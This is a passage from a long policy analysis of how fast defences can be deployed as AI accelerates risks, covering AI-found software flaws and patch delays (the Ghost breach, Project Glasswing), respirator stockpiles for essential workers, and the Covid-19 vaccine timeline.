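The 4% in that example is the number people dispute most. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) gives a reason to expect it to rise. The essay claims that nobody today knows enough to build a germ that would kill everyone. But AI speeds up biology in general, so shared scientific knowledge would grow until someone could, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. That point may come by 2036 if AI packs a century of progress into a decade. The essay argues that only an AI system with complete control over dangerous research could remove the risk, and that such a system would come later, if at all.

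The essay replies to people who want to hurry AI so that it can protect humanity from pandemics. One reader objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up research but not the institutions and tools that manage the danger. The reader cited cybersecurity, where defenders with early access to a powerful model can patch flaws first, as Anthropic arranged under Project Glasswing. Another doubted that the risk starts near zero, since some states may have been able to cause a pandemic for decades without wanting to. A third wanted people to steer AI toward defense and monitoring, which might gain time without slowing AI. The War on the Rocks essay also predicts that AI biology tools will produce cures before they cause harm.

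In cybersecurity, a head start of a few weeks helps a great deal because patches spread quickly. A vaccine that AI designs a few weeks before an attack still has to go through trials and manufacturing, so in biology the head start has to be about as long as the lead time.

Skeptics doubt that attackers have been held back by a lack of better designs. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They consider biological weapons hard to make and also bad weapons, because an attacker cannot aim them or control their timing. The 2001 anthrax letters are the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to have killed anyone. AI makes some steps in building a biological weapon easier, but it also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so someone who wants to cause harm still has little reason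 to choose a biological one. Olvera accepts that automated laboratories or new kinds of attacker could change this.

If she is right, the chance of an attack may be far below 4% a year. At 0.1%, the delay in the example would cost $10 million, and the country should wait. But a severe pandemic does much more than $50 billion of harm. If the defense would avert $2 trillion of harm, the year's delay would cost $1 billion even at 0.1%. So the skeptics' case does much more to weaken the argument for hurrying defenses against small attacks than the argument for hurrying defenses against pandemics.

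Some defenses are needed now, regardless of AI, because the threat listed for them in the table already exists. Masks and clean air, for example, would also help against a natural virus like the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, according to Steph Guerra on a RAND podcast (2026).

### Buying time by slowing AI

Another way to catch up is to delay the date by which a defense is needed. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay calling for companies to pace frontier AI development, and Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are much better. If a slowdown delayed every date in the table by one year, a country that started in January 2027 would have a 10% chance of being late instead of 25%. A two-year slowdown would cut that chance to zero. If the country responded to a one-year slowdown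 by starting a year later, its chance of being late would still be 25%.

A slowdown that adds a year or two would give far more time than a software patch needs, and about enough for the pump that takes 24 months. Operation Patchlight, the proposed program to secure open-source code, would take three years, and US agencies have roughly four to nine years to change their encryption. A slowdown could let a country finish a defense it has already ordered, but if work began only when the slowdown did, it would end before most of these defenses were done.

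Slowing AI development may also give defenders less time than it seems to. The War on the Rocks essay argues that slowing the largest models would probably do little in biology, because the tools that matter most there are specialized and cost a fraction as much to build. Defenders would also wait longer for better AI labor. The pauses so far have been brief. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, paused training of its most capable systems, and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

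## Software defenses and the points where they slow down

AI labor speeds up software defenses more than any other kind of defense. AI systems can search code for flaws, write and test fixes, watch networks for intruders, and investigate break-ins. Software fixes don't have to be manufactured, so they avoid delays like the waterworks' 12-month wait for a factory. But they still often take months to protect users, because each user has to install them.

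### One flaw from discovery to confirmation

Ghost is a free program for running blogs and newsletters, and its developer says more than 100,000 websites use it. On February 15, 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in Ghost that he had found using the company's Claude model. Ghost pasted text from visitors' requests straight into a database command, so a stranger could read a site's whole database, including a key that gives control over every page.

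Carlini checked Claude's finding by hand, tried to write a patch, and emailed the people who maintain Ghost's code. They replied the same day and released a corrected version on February 16, according to Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*. Their fix also added automated tests to check that ordinary requests still worked.

Disclosure, repair, testing and release therefore took about a day, but installation took far longer. On May 7, 80 days after the release, the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab found attackers using the flaw to plant malicious code on sites that had not updated. QiAnXin XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) counts 156 compromised sites by May 10 and more than 700 by May 17. For a site still running the old version on May 7, instant repair would have saved one day out of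 at least 81.

Some site owners may have needed more than a routine update. OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version from 3.24.0 onward as affected and 6.19.1 as fixed, so a site on version 4 apparently had to move up two major versions.

After installing a fix, an owner still has to confirm that it worked. Updating Ghost closes the hole, but it doesn't cancel a key that attackers have stolen or remove the code they planted. QiAnXin XLab told owners to replace all their keys and passwords, clean their pages and check their logs. By May 17, one site had removed the first group's code but carried code from a different group. The fix may also be incomplete. In November 2026 the maintainers of Drupal, another program for running websites, issued another fix because an earlier one had left some sites in unusual states open to takeover,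 according to The Hacker News (2026).

The Ghost attacks also show the limits of faster monitoring. QiAnXin XLab found the victims by scanning public pages for the planted code and used AI to help sort them by industry. It started warning owners on May 10, but most never replied. Monitoring worked better at a bank that used an Anthropic model to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, because the bank could block the payment itself.

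### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

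*Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

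Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table compares its May figures with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in November. Some of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the project's public page.

| Open-source flaws, running totals | May 22 | November 2 |
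|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about 3 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some of the reports are wrong and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

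People also have to check most findings before anyone reports them. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is, and Anthropic calls this review the "rate limiting step". By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, which left about three quarters waiting. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average.

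Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning service, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the service drafts a patch for each confirmed finding, which a person must approve. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies controlling their own code, while open-source projects depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A government could shorten the delay caused by relying on volunteers by paying maintainers.

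In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves, which shifts work from outside firms to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, analyzed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

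Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, considers the results a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on its summary page. Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Garrity also thinks the jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, shows that other people are finding the flaws first. The jump is weak evidence of this because Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" when two of its own entries turn out to be the same bug.

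Garrity has a better argument about danger. He linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or fixes may have reached users in time. But attackers used one of the two, the Ghost flaw, to compromise more than 700 sites.

### How much faster protection arrives

The best recent measurements of patching come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Verizon looked at flaws on a US government list of those known to be used by attackers, since organizations have the most reason to fix these quickly. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers now need hours to break in instead of months, according to ThaiCERT's summary of Verizon's findings, *Verizon DBIR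 Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Nearly all of these data predate Glasswing.

The method used for the pump can also be applied to these measurements. The calculation uses an assumed 30 days to find a flaw and Anthropic's average of two weeks to repair it. The table shows what happens if AI makes both steps ten times faster and installation takes as long as before.

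| Where the flaw is | Installation (days) | Total before (days) | Total after (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that updates itself | 2 (assumed) | 46 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| A typical organization | 43 (Verizon's median) | 87 | 47.4 | 1.8 |
| A plant that stops once a year | 182 (average wait) | 226 | 186.4 | 1.2 |

The same AI labor protects a self-updating browser seven times sooner but the plant only about a fifth sooner. For the typical organization, even instant discovery and repair would at most roughly double the speed of protection. The table leaves out the queue for human review, so the real gains are probably smaller.

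Total time also hides the risk from attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. An organization that installs the patch 43 days after its release is safe from them if they need 60 days to build an attack, but exposed for 42 days if they need only one. Repairing the flaw faster doesn't help, because these attackers start only when the patch comes out. Faster discovery and repair do help against attackers who find the flaw on their own, but AI is also making it easier for them to find flaws.

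Finding flaws faster can even slow the installation of patches by lengthening the queue. Verizon found that the median organization had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Verizon's median also grew by 11 days in one year, which would cancel most of the 12.6 days that a tenfold faster repair saves. After Glasswing began, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

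### Why installation stays slow

An update can break other programs, so careful organizations test it on a spare system first. AI labor can shorten that testing, but it helps less with operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves.

Operators usually change such systems only during a maintenance window, a planned period when they can take the equipment offline. A nuclear power station, for example, typically stops to refuel every 18 to 24 months. An operator can add a window in an emergency and accept the lost output, so part of the delay is a financial choice.

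Safety certification adds another delay. Suppose a controller shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. After a change to the controller's software, an engineer has to show that the shutdown still works, sometimes by testing it on the real boiler. AI can prepare the tests and the paperwork, but the operator still has to stop the boiler and someone has to sign off on the change.

Some equipment stays in use after its manufacturer closes. An AI system might be able to write a fix without the original code, but many devices accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. If nobody has the company's signing key, the fix may be impossible to install. The owner then has to replace the device or disconnect it from the network.

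Other equipment has no backup, such as a town's only water pump. A second pump would let the town update one controller while the other ran. If that cut the wait from 182 days to an ordinary organization's 43, the total in the table's last row would fall from 226 days to 87. Without the second pump, AI that made discovery and repair ten times faster would cut the total only to 186.4 days. But the second pump has to be ordered and built, so it has the same kind of lead time as physical defenses.

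### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Anthropic expects defenders to come out ahead eventually, once important code is much harder to break into and hacking is less common. Developers can find and remove flaws in their own code before releasing it, so those flaws never need a patch. Defenders can also permanently fix flaws that attackers could once have used for decades, like the one in OpenBSD. The evidence for this forecast is mostly the large number of flaws that Mozilla, Cloudflare and others have found. These organizations have skilled staff and control their own code, and most of the figures come through Anthropic, which sells the tools. Nobody has yet shown that break-ins have fallen as a result. The forecast also assumes that developers, who increasingly use AI to write code, won't add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones.

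The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that advises on computer security, warned in April that attackers would gain more in the near term because organizations' patching processes were not designed for so many flaws. It expected security teams to be overwhelmed, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Verizon's data and the Ghost attacks support the concern about slow patching but are weaker evidence about AI. Verizon's researchers blame organizations' trouble keeping up with patches more than AI-assisted attacks, although they expect new models to make matters worse, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports. Nearly half of the hacked Ghost sites were personal blogs, so the attacks are weak evidence about infrastructure such as power stations. The claim that old infrastructure will stay exposed for years is based more on how operators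 maintain it than on measurements.

Both forecasts can be right, since Anthropic's fits software that developers keep updating and the more pessimistic one fits equipment that operators rarely update. Much also depends on how long defenders have better tools than attackers. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which would give a typical organization time to install an existing patch but would be too short for a plant that has just missed its yearly shutdown. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start is even that long. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to check its results. If he is right, attackers may already have tools that are just as good.

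Planners therefore have more to gain from speeding up review and installation than from funding more discovery. Operation Patchlight, the proposed program for open-source code, would probably protect more people if it paid maintainers as well as providing AI tools and computing. For equipment that must wait for a patch, Anthropic recommends other protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, stricter default settings and detailed logs. Operators can start on these before the next yearly stop.

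## Stockpiling respirators

Unlike a software patch, every mask has to be manufactured, but a government can buy masks before an outbreak. It then has to get them to people quickly and make sure they fit. Much of the planning for this kind of defense draws on two studies from 2025.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving, explained his four-part plan in an interview with Wiblin: protective equipment such as masks, buildings hardened against germs, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three should keep people alive and essential services running until scientists have a vaccine or a cure. They work against any germ, because every germ has to get into a body and none can pass through a wall. The goal is to get a reusable respirator to essential workers within 24 hours of an emergency. By the plan's estimate, the United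 States could store 30 million of them by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report, use three invented outbreaks to work out what equipment the country would need:

- **Fast:** a deadly airborne germ spreads quickly from person to person.
- **Silent:** a similar germ infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms.
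- **Saturating:** a germ multiplies in the environment, so people can catch it without meeting an infected person.

To leave a safety margin, they assume that everyone infected dies, though they are not confident that such germs are possible. They also assume a nearly perfect response, in which everyone except vital workers stays home after the first death and a vaccine reaches the whole country 130 days later. The report estimates that there are 16 million vital workers, who keep services such as power, water and food supply going.

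In the fast scenario, infections double every 3.43 days, as they did in China's Hubei province under lockdown in early 2020. Going from one infected worker to 8 million takes about 23 doublings, so half the vital workers catch the germ by day 79, at least seven weeks before the vaccine arrives. Masks and cleaner air have to protect workers until then. In the silent scenario, half the population catches the germ by day 44, and the masks stay in warehouses unless an early-warning system detects the germ first. In the saturating scenario, workers would also need sealed shelters and full protective suits.

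### How much a mask protects

A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in 1% of the particles they would without the mask. Usually more particles leak around the edge of a mask than pass through its filter, so the factor depends heavily on fit.

If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks with a factor of 100, the infected person's mask lets out 1% of the germs and the healthy person's mask lets in 1% of those, so one germ in 10,000 gets through. But many reusable respirators have a valve that releases the wearer's breath unfiltered, and if the infected person's has one, the combined factor can fall to about 100. The factor is also only 100 in the saturating scenario, because the germs don't come from someone wearing a mask.

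The claim also depends on everyone keeping their mask on. If colleagues in a shared room remove their masks together for five minutes of an eight-hour shift, their combined factor for the whole shift falls from 10,000 to about 95, ignoring the time that germs take to build up and clear. Patel and colleagues therefore assume that workers eat, drink and sleep only outdoors or at home.

They calculate the protection needed in the fast scenario for an emergency worker who spends 100 hours in rooms with one infected person for every ten cubic meters. Each infected person releases 10,000 germs an hour, one germ is enough to infect, and the worker breathes one cubic meter of air an hour. This gives:

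Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

Here Pᵢ is the factor of the healthy worker's mask, Pₒ is the factor of the infected person's mask for outgoing breath, and λ is the number of times an hour the room's air is in effect replaced. In a US government study, some elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters, averaged a factor of 200 during simulated work. Patel and colleagues assume that a version without a valve would filter outgoing breath equally well. With two such masks, the room needs 2.5 air changes an hour to reach 100,000 (200 × 200 × 2.5). With two masks that have a factor of 100, it would need 10.

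This target is lenient for the most exposed workers, because it allows them to breathe in one infectious dose on average. Under the usual formula for such models, 1 − e^(−dose), this means a 63% chance of infection. Cutting the chance to 5% would take about 20 times as much protection. Most vital workers would face much less exposure than this emergency worker.

### Comparing the masks

The table combines the prices and protection factors in Snyder-Beattie's plan with RAND's figures for simulated work. The shelf lives of surgical masks and N95s are typical values.

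| Type | Factor in the plan | Factor in simulated work | Price each | How long one lasts in use | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | | $0.05–$0.10 | A day | A few years |
| N95 (disposable) | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | $0.50–$1 | A day or two | About 5 years |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | 100–1,000 | $20–$80 | 6 months on one set of filters | Mask 5–10 years, filters 2–5 |
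| Powered respirator (a fan blows filtered air to the face) | About 10,000 | 100–1,000 with a loose facepiece, 10,000–100,000 with a hood | $600–$2,500 | Years, with new filters and batteries | Depends on the battery |

The two sets of figures differ on N95s. If RAND's are right, a well-fitting N95 protects about as well as an elastomeric half-mask, whose main advantage is then that people can reuse it. US regulators assign both types a protection factor of only 10, a cautious figure that about 95% of wearers should exceed. Two masks at that level would need 1,000 air changes an hour to meet the target, which is impossible in practice. The case for masks therefore depends on most people getting a much better fit than the regulators' figure assumes.

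Reusable elastomeric respirators would cost less to stockpile than disposable N95s. If 30 million workers used one N95 a day for 180 days, they would need 5.4 billion, costing $2.7 billion to $5.4 billion. 3M, a large US manufacturer, would take more than two years to make that many at its highest pandemic rate. Giving each worker one elastomeric respirator would cost $600 million to $2.4 billion. Giving each worker a powered respirator would cost at least $18 billion, so these make sense mainly for people with the most dangerous jobs and people whose faces no tight mask fits, such as men with beards.

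### Testing the $500 million budget

Estimates of the number of essential workers range from 12 million to 45 million in the studies the plan cites. The table gives the cost of one elastomeric respirator for each worker, excluding spares, storage and delivery.

| Price per mask | 16 million workers | 30 million | 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (Snyder-Beattie's target) | $160 million | $300 million | $450 million |
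| $20 (lowest listed price) | $320 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| $25 (RAND, bought over 3–5 years) | $400 million | $750 million | $1.1 billion |
| $50 (RAND, bought within a year) | $800 million | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $80 (highest listed price) | $1.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |

A budget of $500 million for 30 million masks allows $16.67 each, which is less than the lowest listed price. At $20 each, the budget would buy only 25 million masks and leave nothing for delivery. It would be enough if the price fell to $10, which would leave $200 million for everything else. Snyder-Beattie presents $10 as a goal, though some overseas manufacturers claim to make such masks for less than $5. A buyer would have to check that the cheap masks fit, filter exhaled air and still work after storage.

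The deadline makes the budget harder to meet. RAND assumes that buying the masks within one year would double the price, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. A government that ordered 30 million masks at the start of 2027 for delivery by the end of the year might therefore pay $1.5 billion, three times the budget. Spreading the order over three to five years would save $750 million but leave many workers without masks in the meantime.

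AI labor could help design a mask that is cheaper to mold or fits more faces, but a new design would need testing and approval.

### What limited production in 2020

The federal government keeps emergency medicines and equipment in the Strategic National Stockpile. The government added protective equipment in 2006, used much of it in the 2009 flu pandemic and never significantly replaced it, according to ISEA's *Safety Equipment Industry Applauds Executive Action to Restructure Strategic National Stockpile*. ISEA represents equipment makers, who profit from larger stockpiles, but the shortage in 2020 supports its account. By April 8 of that year, the government was sending out all its remaining protective equipment (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). New York City had asked for 2.2 million N95s and received 78,000, many of them expired,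 according to Becker's Hospital Review's *'Better than a bandana or scarf'*.

Factories did increase production. Supply Chain Dive reports that by early 2021 3M was making N95s at a rate of 2.5 billion a year, which its executives called a fourfold increase over 2019. The company's other documents support the claim. In March 2020 3M (2020) announced that it had doubled global output to 1.1 billion a year, which implies about 550 million before the pandemic and a total increase of about 4.5-fold. In the United States, 3M's output rose from 22 million a month to more than 95 million, or about 4.3 times as many.

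The first doubling took about two months because 3M had kept spare capacity idle since the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. Further increases required new production lines. In early April, 3M expected additional capacity to start arriving in 60 to 90 days, and there was also a global shortage of melt-blown filter fabric. Money was a smaller obstacle, since 3M had invested just over $80 million in the expansion by May (3M, 2020).

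Even 95 million N95s a month would be only about three each for 30 million essential workers. Other manufacturers would add to that, but they would have only 79 days in the fast scenario, and 3M took most of that long to first double its output. A country that relied on factories in such an outbreak would get most of its masks too late.

### What to store and who renews it

A stockpile for the fast scenario should consist mainly of elastomeric respirators that filter exhaled air, in several sizes, with spare filters. Governments that already own masks with valves could buy adapters that filter the air leaving them. RAND also suggests developing machines that add a rubber seal to stored N95s to make them reusable. Both options would use existing stock, so factories would have to make fewer new masks.

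The yearly cost of a stockpile depends on the masks' price and shelf life. Snyder-Beattie expects a $10 mask to last 20 years, so 30 million would cost $15 million a year. If each mask costs $25 and lasts five years, they would cost $150 million a year, plus new filters. The expiry date is partly a legal limit. According to Lab Manager, an expired respirator loses its federal approval and employers can't use it to meet workplace rules, although authorities may allow it in an emergency, as they did in 2020. A stockpile manager could test samples of old masks before throwing out the batch. A federal program already does this for stored medicines and usually extends their shelf life by 12 to 24 months at first, according to the *Inventory Overview* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which runs the national stockpile.

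Another way to avoid waste is to rotate the stock. A supplier stores the government's masks, sells the oldest to ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones. In *Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies* (2026), the Defense Health Agency asks companies about such an arrangement for up to 9 million N95s. If the masks have a five-year shelf life, the supplier would have to sell 1.8 million a year, which is easy because hospitals and builders use so many. Rotating 30 million elastomerics with the same shelf life would take 6 million sales a year, but each customer needs only one every few years, so governments will probably have to pay to replace most of them.

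Many US states bought masks and gowns in a hurry in 2020 and then let them expire at the same time. At least 15 states had thrown some away by the end of 2023, according to an Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2023). Ohio sold 393,000 gowns for $2,451 and discarded another 7.2 million. Washington State spent about $364 million on protective equipment in the first year of the pandemic and later threw out part of it, according to Crosscut (2024). Buying 6 million masks a year for five years would spread out the expiry dates and give factories steady orders. Patel and colleagues consider steady orders the best way to keep production capacity available. The workers who make and deliver respirators should get the first batch, because everyone else depends on them for masks.

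### Handing out masks within a day

Snyder-Beattie imagines essential workers waking up to find a respirator on their doorstep. That would mean delivering 30 million packages in one day, more than the US Postal Service handles on a typical day, and its own staff would need masks first. Someone would also need an up-to-date list of the workers and their addresses. Keeping masks at power stations, waterworks and hospitals avoids most of this work. Employers know their staff and can check in advance that the masks fit them. However, thousands of small stockpiles are harder to inspect than a few warehouses. RAND suggests that the government could require hospitals to keep 100 days of respiratory protection on site.

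The national stockpile's usual process is slower. A state asks for supplies, the federal government approves the request, and the state decides who gets them. Patel and colleagues suggest a separate federal stockpile that could send masks to vital workers without waiting for requests.

Fitting respirators may take longer than delivering them. RAND recommends having enough equipment to fit-test 16 million workers in a week. If each test takes 15 minutes and testers work eight hours a day for all seven days, that would require about 71,000 testers. Testing workers in ordinary years and recording their sizes would remove this step from the emergency. AI labor can help with fitting, for example through a phone app that recommends a size and checks how someone is wearing the respirator.

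People may also stop wearing their masks, even if they fit. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that elastomeric respirators muffle speech, collect moisture and look frightening, and that health workers dislike them. He expects people to tolerate these problems when their lives are at stake. That is plausible in the fast scenario, where infection means death, but less so in an outbreak as mild as Covid.

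### Stockpiles in 2026

The federal stockpile holds about $11.9 billion of supplies, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), but its public inventory doesn't include the number of masks. The stockpile had eight times as many N95s in October 2020 as before the pandemic, according to *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*. Patel and colleagues found a 2021 pilot program for elastomeric respirators without valves but no sign of a large stock.

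Recent decisions have moved responsibility for masks away from the federal government. In the 2025 fiscal year, ASPR closed two warehouses that held protective equipment and a third for frozen products, freeing almost $38 million that year for other projects. *Strategic National Stockpile Overview* (Christie, 2026) describes guidance that states should store commercially available supplies, while the federal government stores those that are not. They share responsibility for commercially available supplies that run short in emergencies, as N95s did in 2020. Christie's March slides also mention talks between the White House and the health department about offering federal protective equipment to states.

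ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* offers states advice, planning tools and exercises for their own stockpiles. The administration's 2027 budget request would end the federal program that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. States that struggled to pay for storage after Covid may therefore have to hold more masks with less federal help.

The government has also funded factories through ASPR, which put $908 million into US production of protective equipment, including N95s, in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. The contracts ASPR still manages from that effort are for gloves and their ingredients. If the Defense Health Agency buys all 9 million N95s, 50,000 people could each use one a day for 180 days.

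Private donors may fill some of the gap. ProEquip, which Coefficient Giving funds, is working toward a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team wants at least three countries with a combined population of 500 million to have enough respirators for six months of essential work by the end of 2027. At RAND's prices, a country that orders in early 2027 to meet that date would pay about twice as much per mask as one that had started three years earlier. The European Union added a medical stockpile, which includes masks, to its shared emergency reserve, rescEU, in March 2020.

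## Vaccine factories, trials and approvals

Most vaccines have to match the germ, so a country can't stockpile them in advance as it can masks. Scientists have to design and test a vaccine during the outbreak, and factories have to make hundreds of millions of doses while respirators keep essential workers alive. The Covid-19 vaccines went through these steps faster than any earlier vaccine. In 2020, *Disease X ver1.0* put the usual time from idea to approval at 10 to 20 years and the previous fastest at five.

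### From published sequence to mass vaccination

On January 11, 2020, Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Two days later, Moderna and US government scientists finalized the design of a vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. After an injection, the body's cells make a harmless piece of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

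Moderna finished the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine for human trials on February 7, 2020, and shipped it on February 24, according to a company release reprinted by Pharma's Almanac (2020). The first volunteer received a dose on March 16 (*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*). The large final trial began on July 27 (NIAID, *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins*, 2020). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on December 18, a week after authorizing a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech. By May 25, 2021, half of US adults were fully vaccinated.

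| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11–13, 2020 | 2 |
| First batch, testing it, preparing the trial | January 13–March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials | March 16–July 27 | 133 |
| Final trial and authorization | July 27–December 18 | 144 |
| Vaccinating half of US adults | December 18–May 25, 2021 | 158 |
| Total | | 500 |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 500 days, so an AI system that designed it instantly would have cut the total to 498.

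The two-day design time is a little misleading, because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which piece of the virus to use. Designing a vaccine against a germ from an unfamiliar family could take far longer. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work. AI labor on design may therefore help most before an outbreak, on the families that scientists understand least.

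### What AI labor could have saved

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) credits large language models with improving antigen design, which means choosing which piece of a germ to show the immune system. Jeff Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, expects that within a few years, designing a vaccine or drug will take hours. AI can do less to shorten the rest of the timeline.

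Making the first batch took 25 days, and testing and releasing it took another 17. The standard test for stray microbes takes 14 days because technicians must wait to see whether anything grows. Another 21 days passed between shipment and the first injection, and AI could shorten much of the paperwork in that period.

Vaccine trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 looks at the immune response and common side effects in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 compares vaccinated people with people who received a placebo. The US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes a company that normally spends six months reviewing phase 2 results before starting phase 3, but spent three weeks in 2020. AI might cut the three weeks to days, but the company had already saved most of the time without it.

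In Moderna's phase 3 trial, volunteers received two doses 28 days apart. The FDA then wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up, to catch late side effects. These two steps take about 89 days, even if every volunteer joins on the first day. The stage took 144 days, so instant recruitment, analysis and approval would have saved 55. Also eliminating the 2 days of design, the 21 days before the first injection and the three weeks spent reviewing early results would bring the saving to 99 days. On this rough but generous estimate, AI labor would have cut 500 days to 401, a speed-up of 1.25.

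A phase 3 trial also has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers, half of them on placebo, and its main result used 170 cases of Covid, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The vaccine therefore prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). Getting that result required about 0.7% of the placebo group to fall ill, which would take one month if 0.7% of people fell ill each month, or ten months if masks and lockdowns cut that rate to a tenth.

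AI could shorten this wait by forecasting where the disease will spread, so that researchers can open trial sites there. In 2020 the United States organized a network of sites with matching protocols in about a month, mainly by drawing on existing resources, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. But better forecasts alone would have saved Pfizer little time. Its trial reached its target number of cases and completed two months of follow-up at about the same time, in mid-November, so the company would still have had to wait for the follow-up.

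In the factory, AI can adjust temperatures and ingredients as a batch runs and catch a failing batch early, which gets more doses out of existing equipment, but it can't supply the ingredients. One plant told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. Plants that could seal vaccine into sterile vials were also in short supply. Foreign technicians had to install and certify equipment, so officials sped up their visas.

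By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, enough to give two doses to about a tenth of Americans. Vaccination peaked in April at roughly 3.4 million shots a day. At that rate, giving two doses to all 330 million Americans would have taken more than six months. The daily number then fell, mainly because fewer unvaccinated people wanted a shot.

### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

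The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments, on May 15, 2020. It saved time mainly by letting companies overlap steps they would normally do in order. At least half of the six companies it supported began human trials before finishing some animal studies. These companies used results from earlier vaccines of the same type or ran the animal studies alongside the trials. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started phase 3 before completing phase 1.

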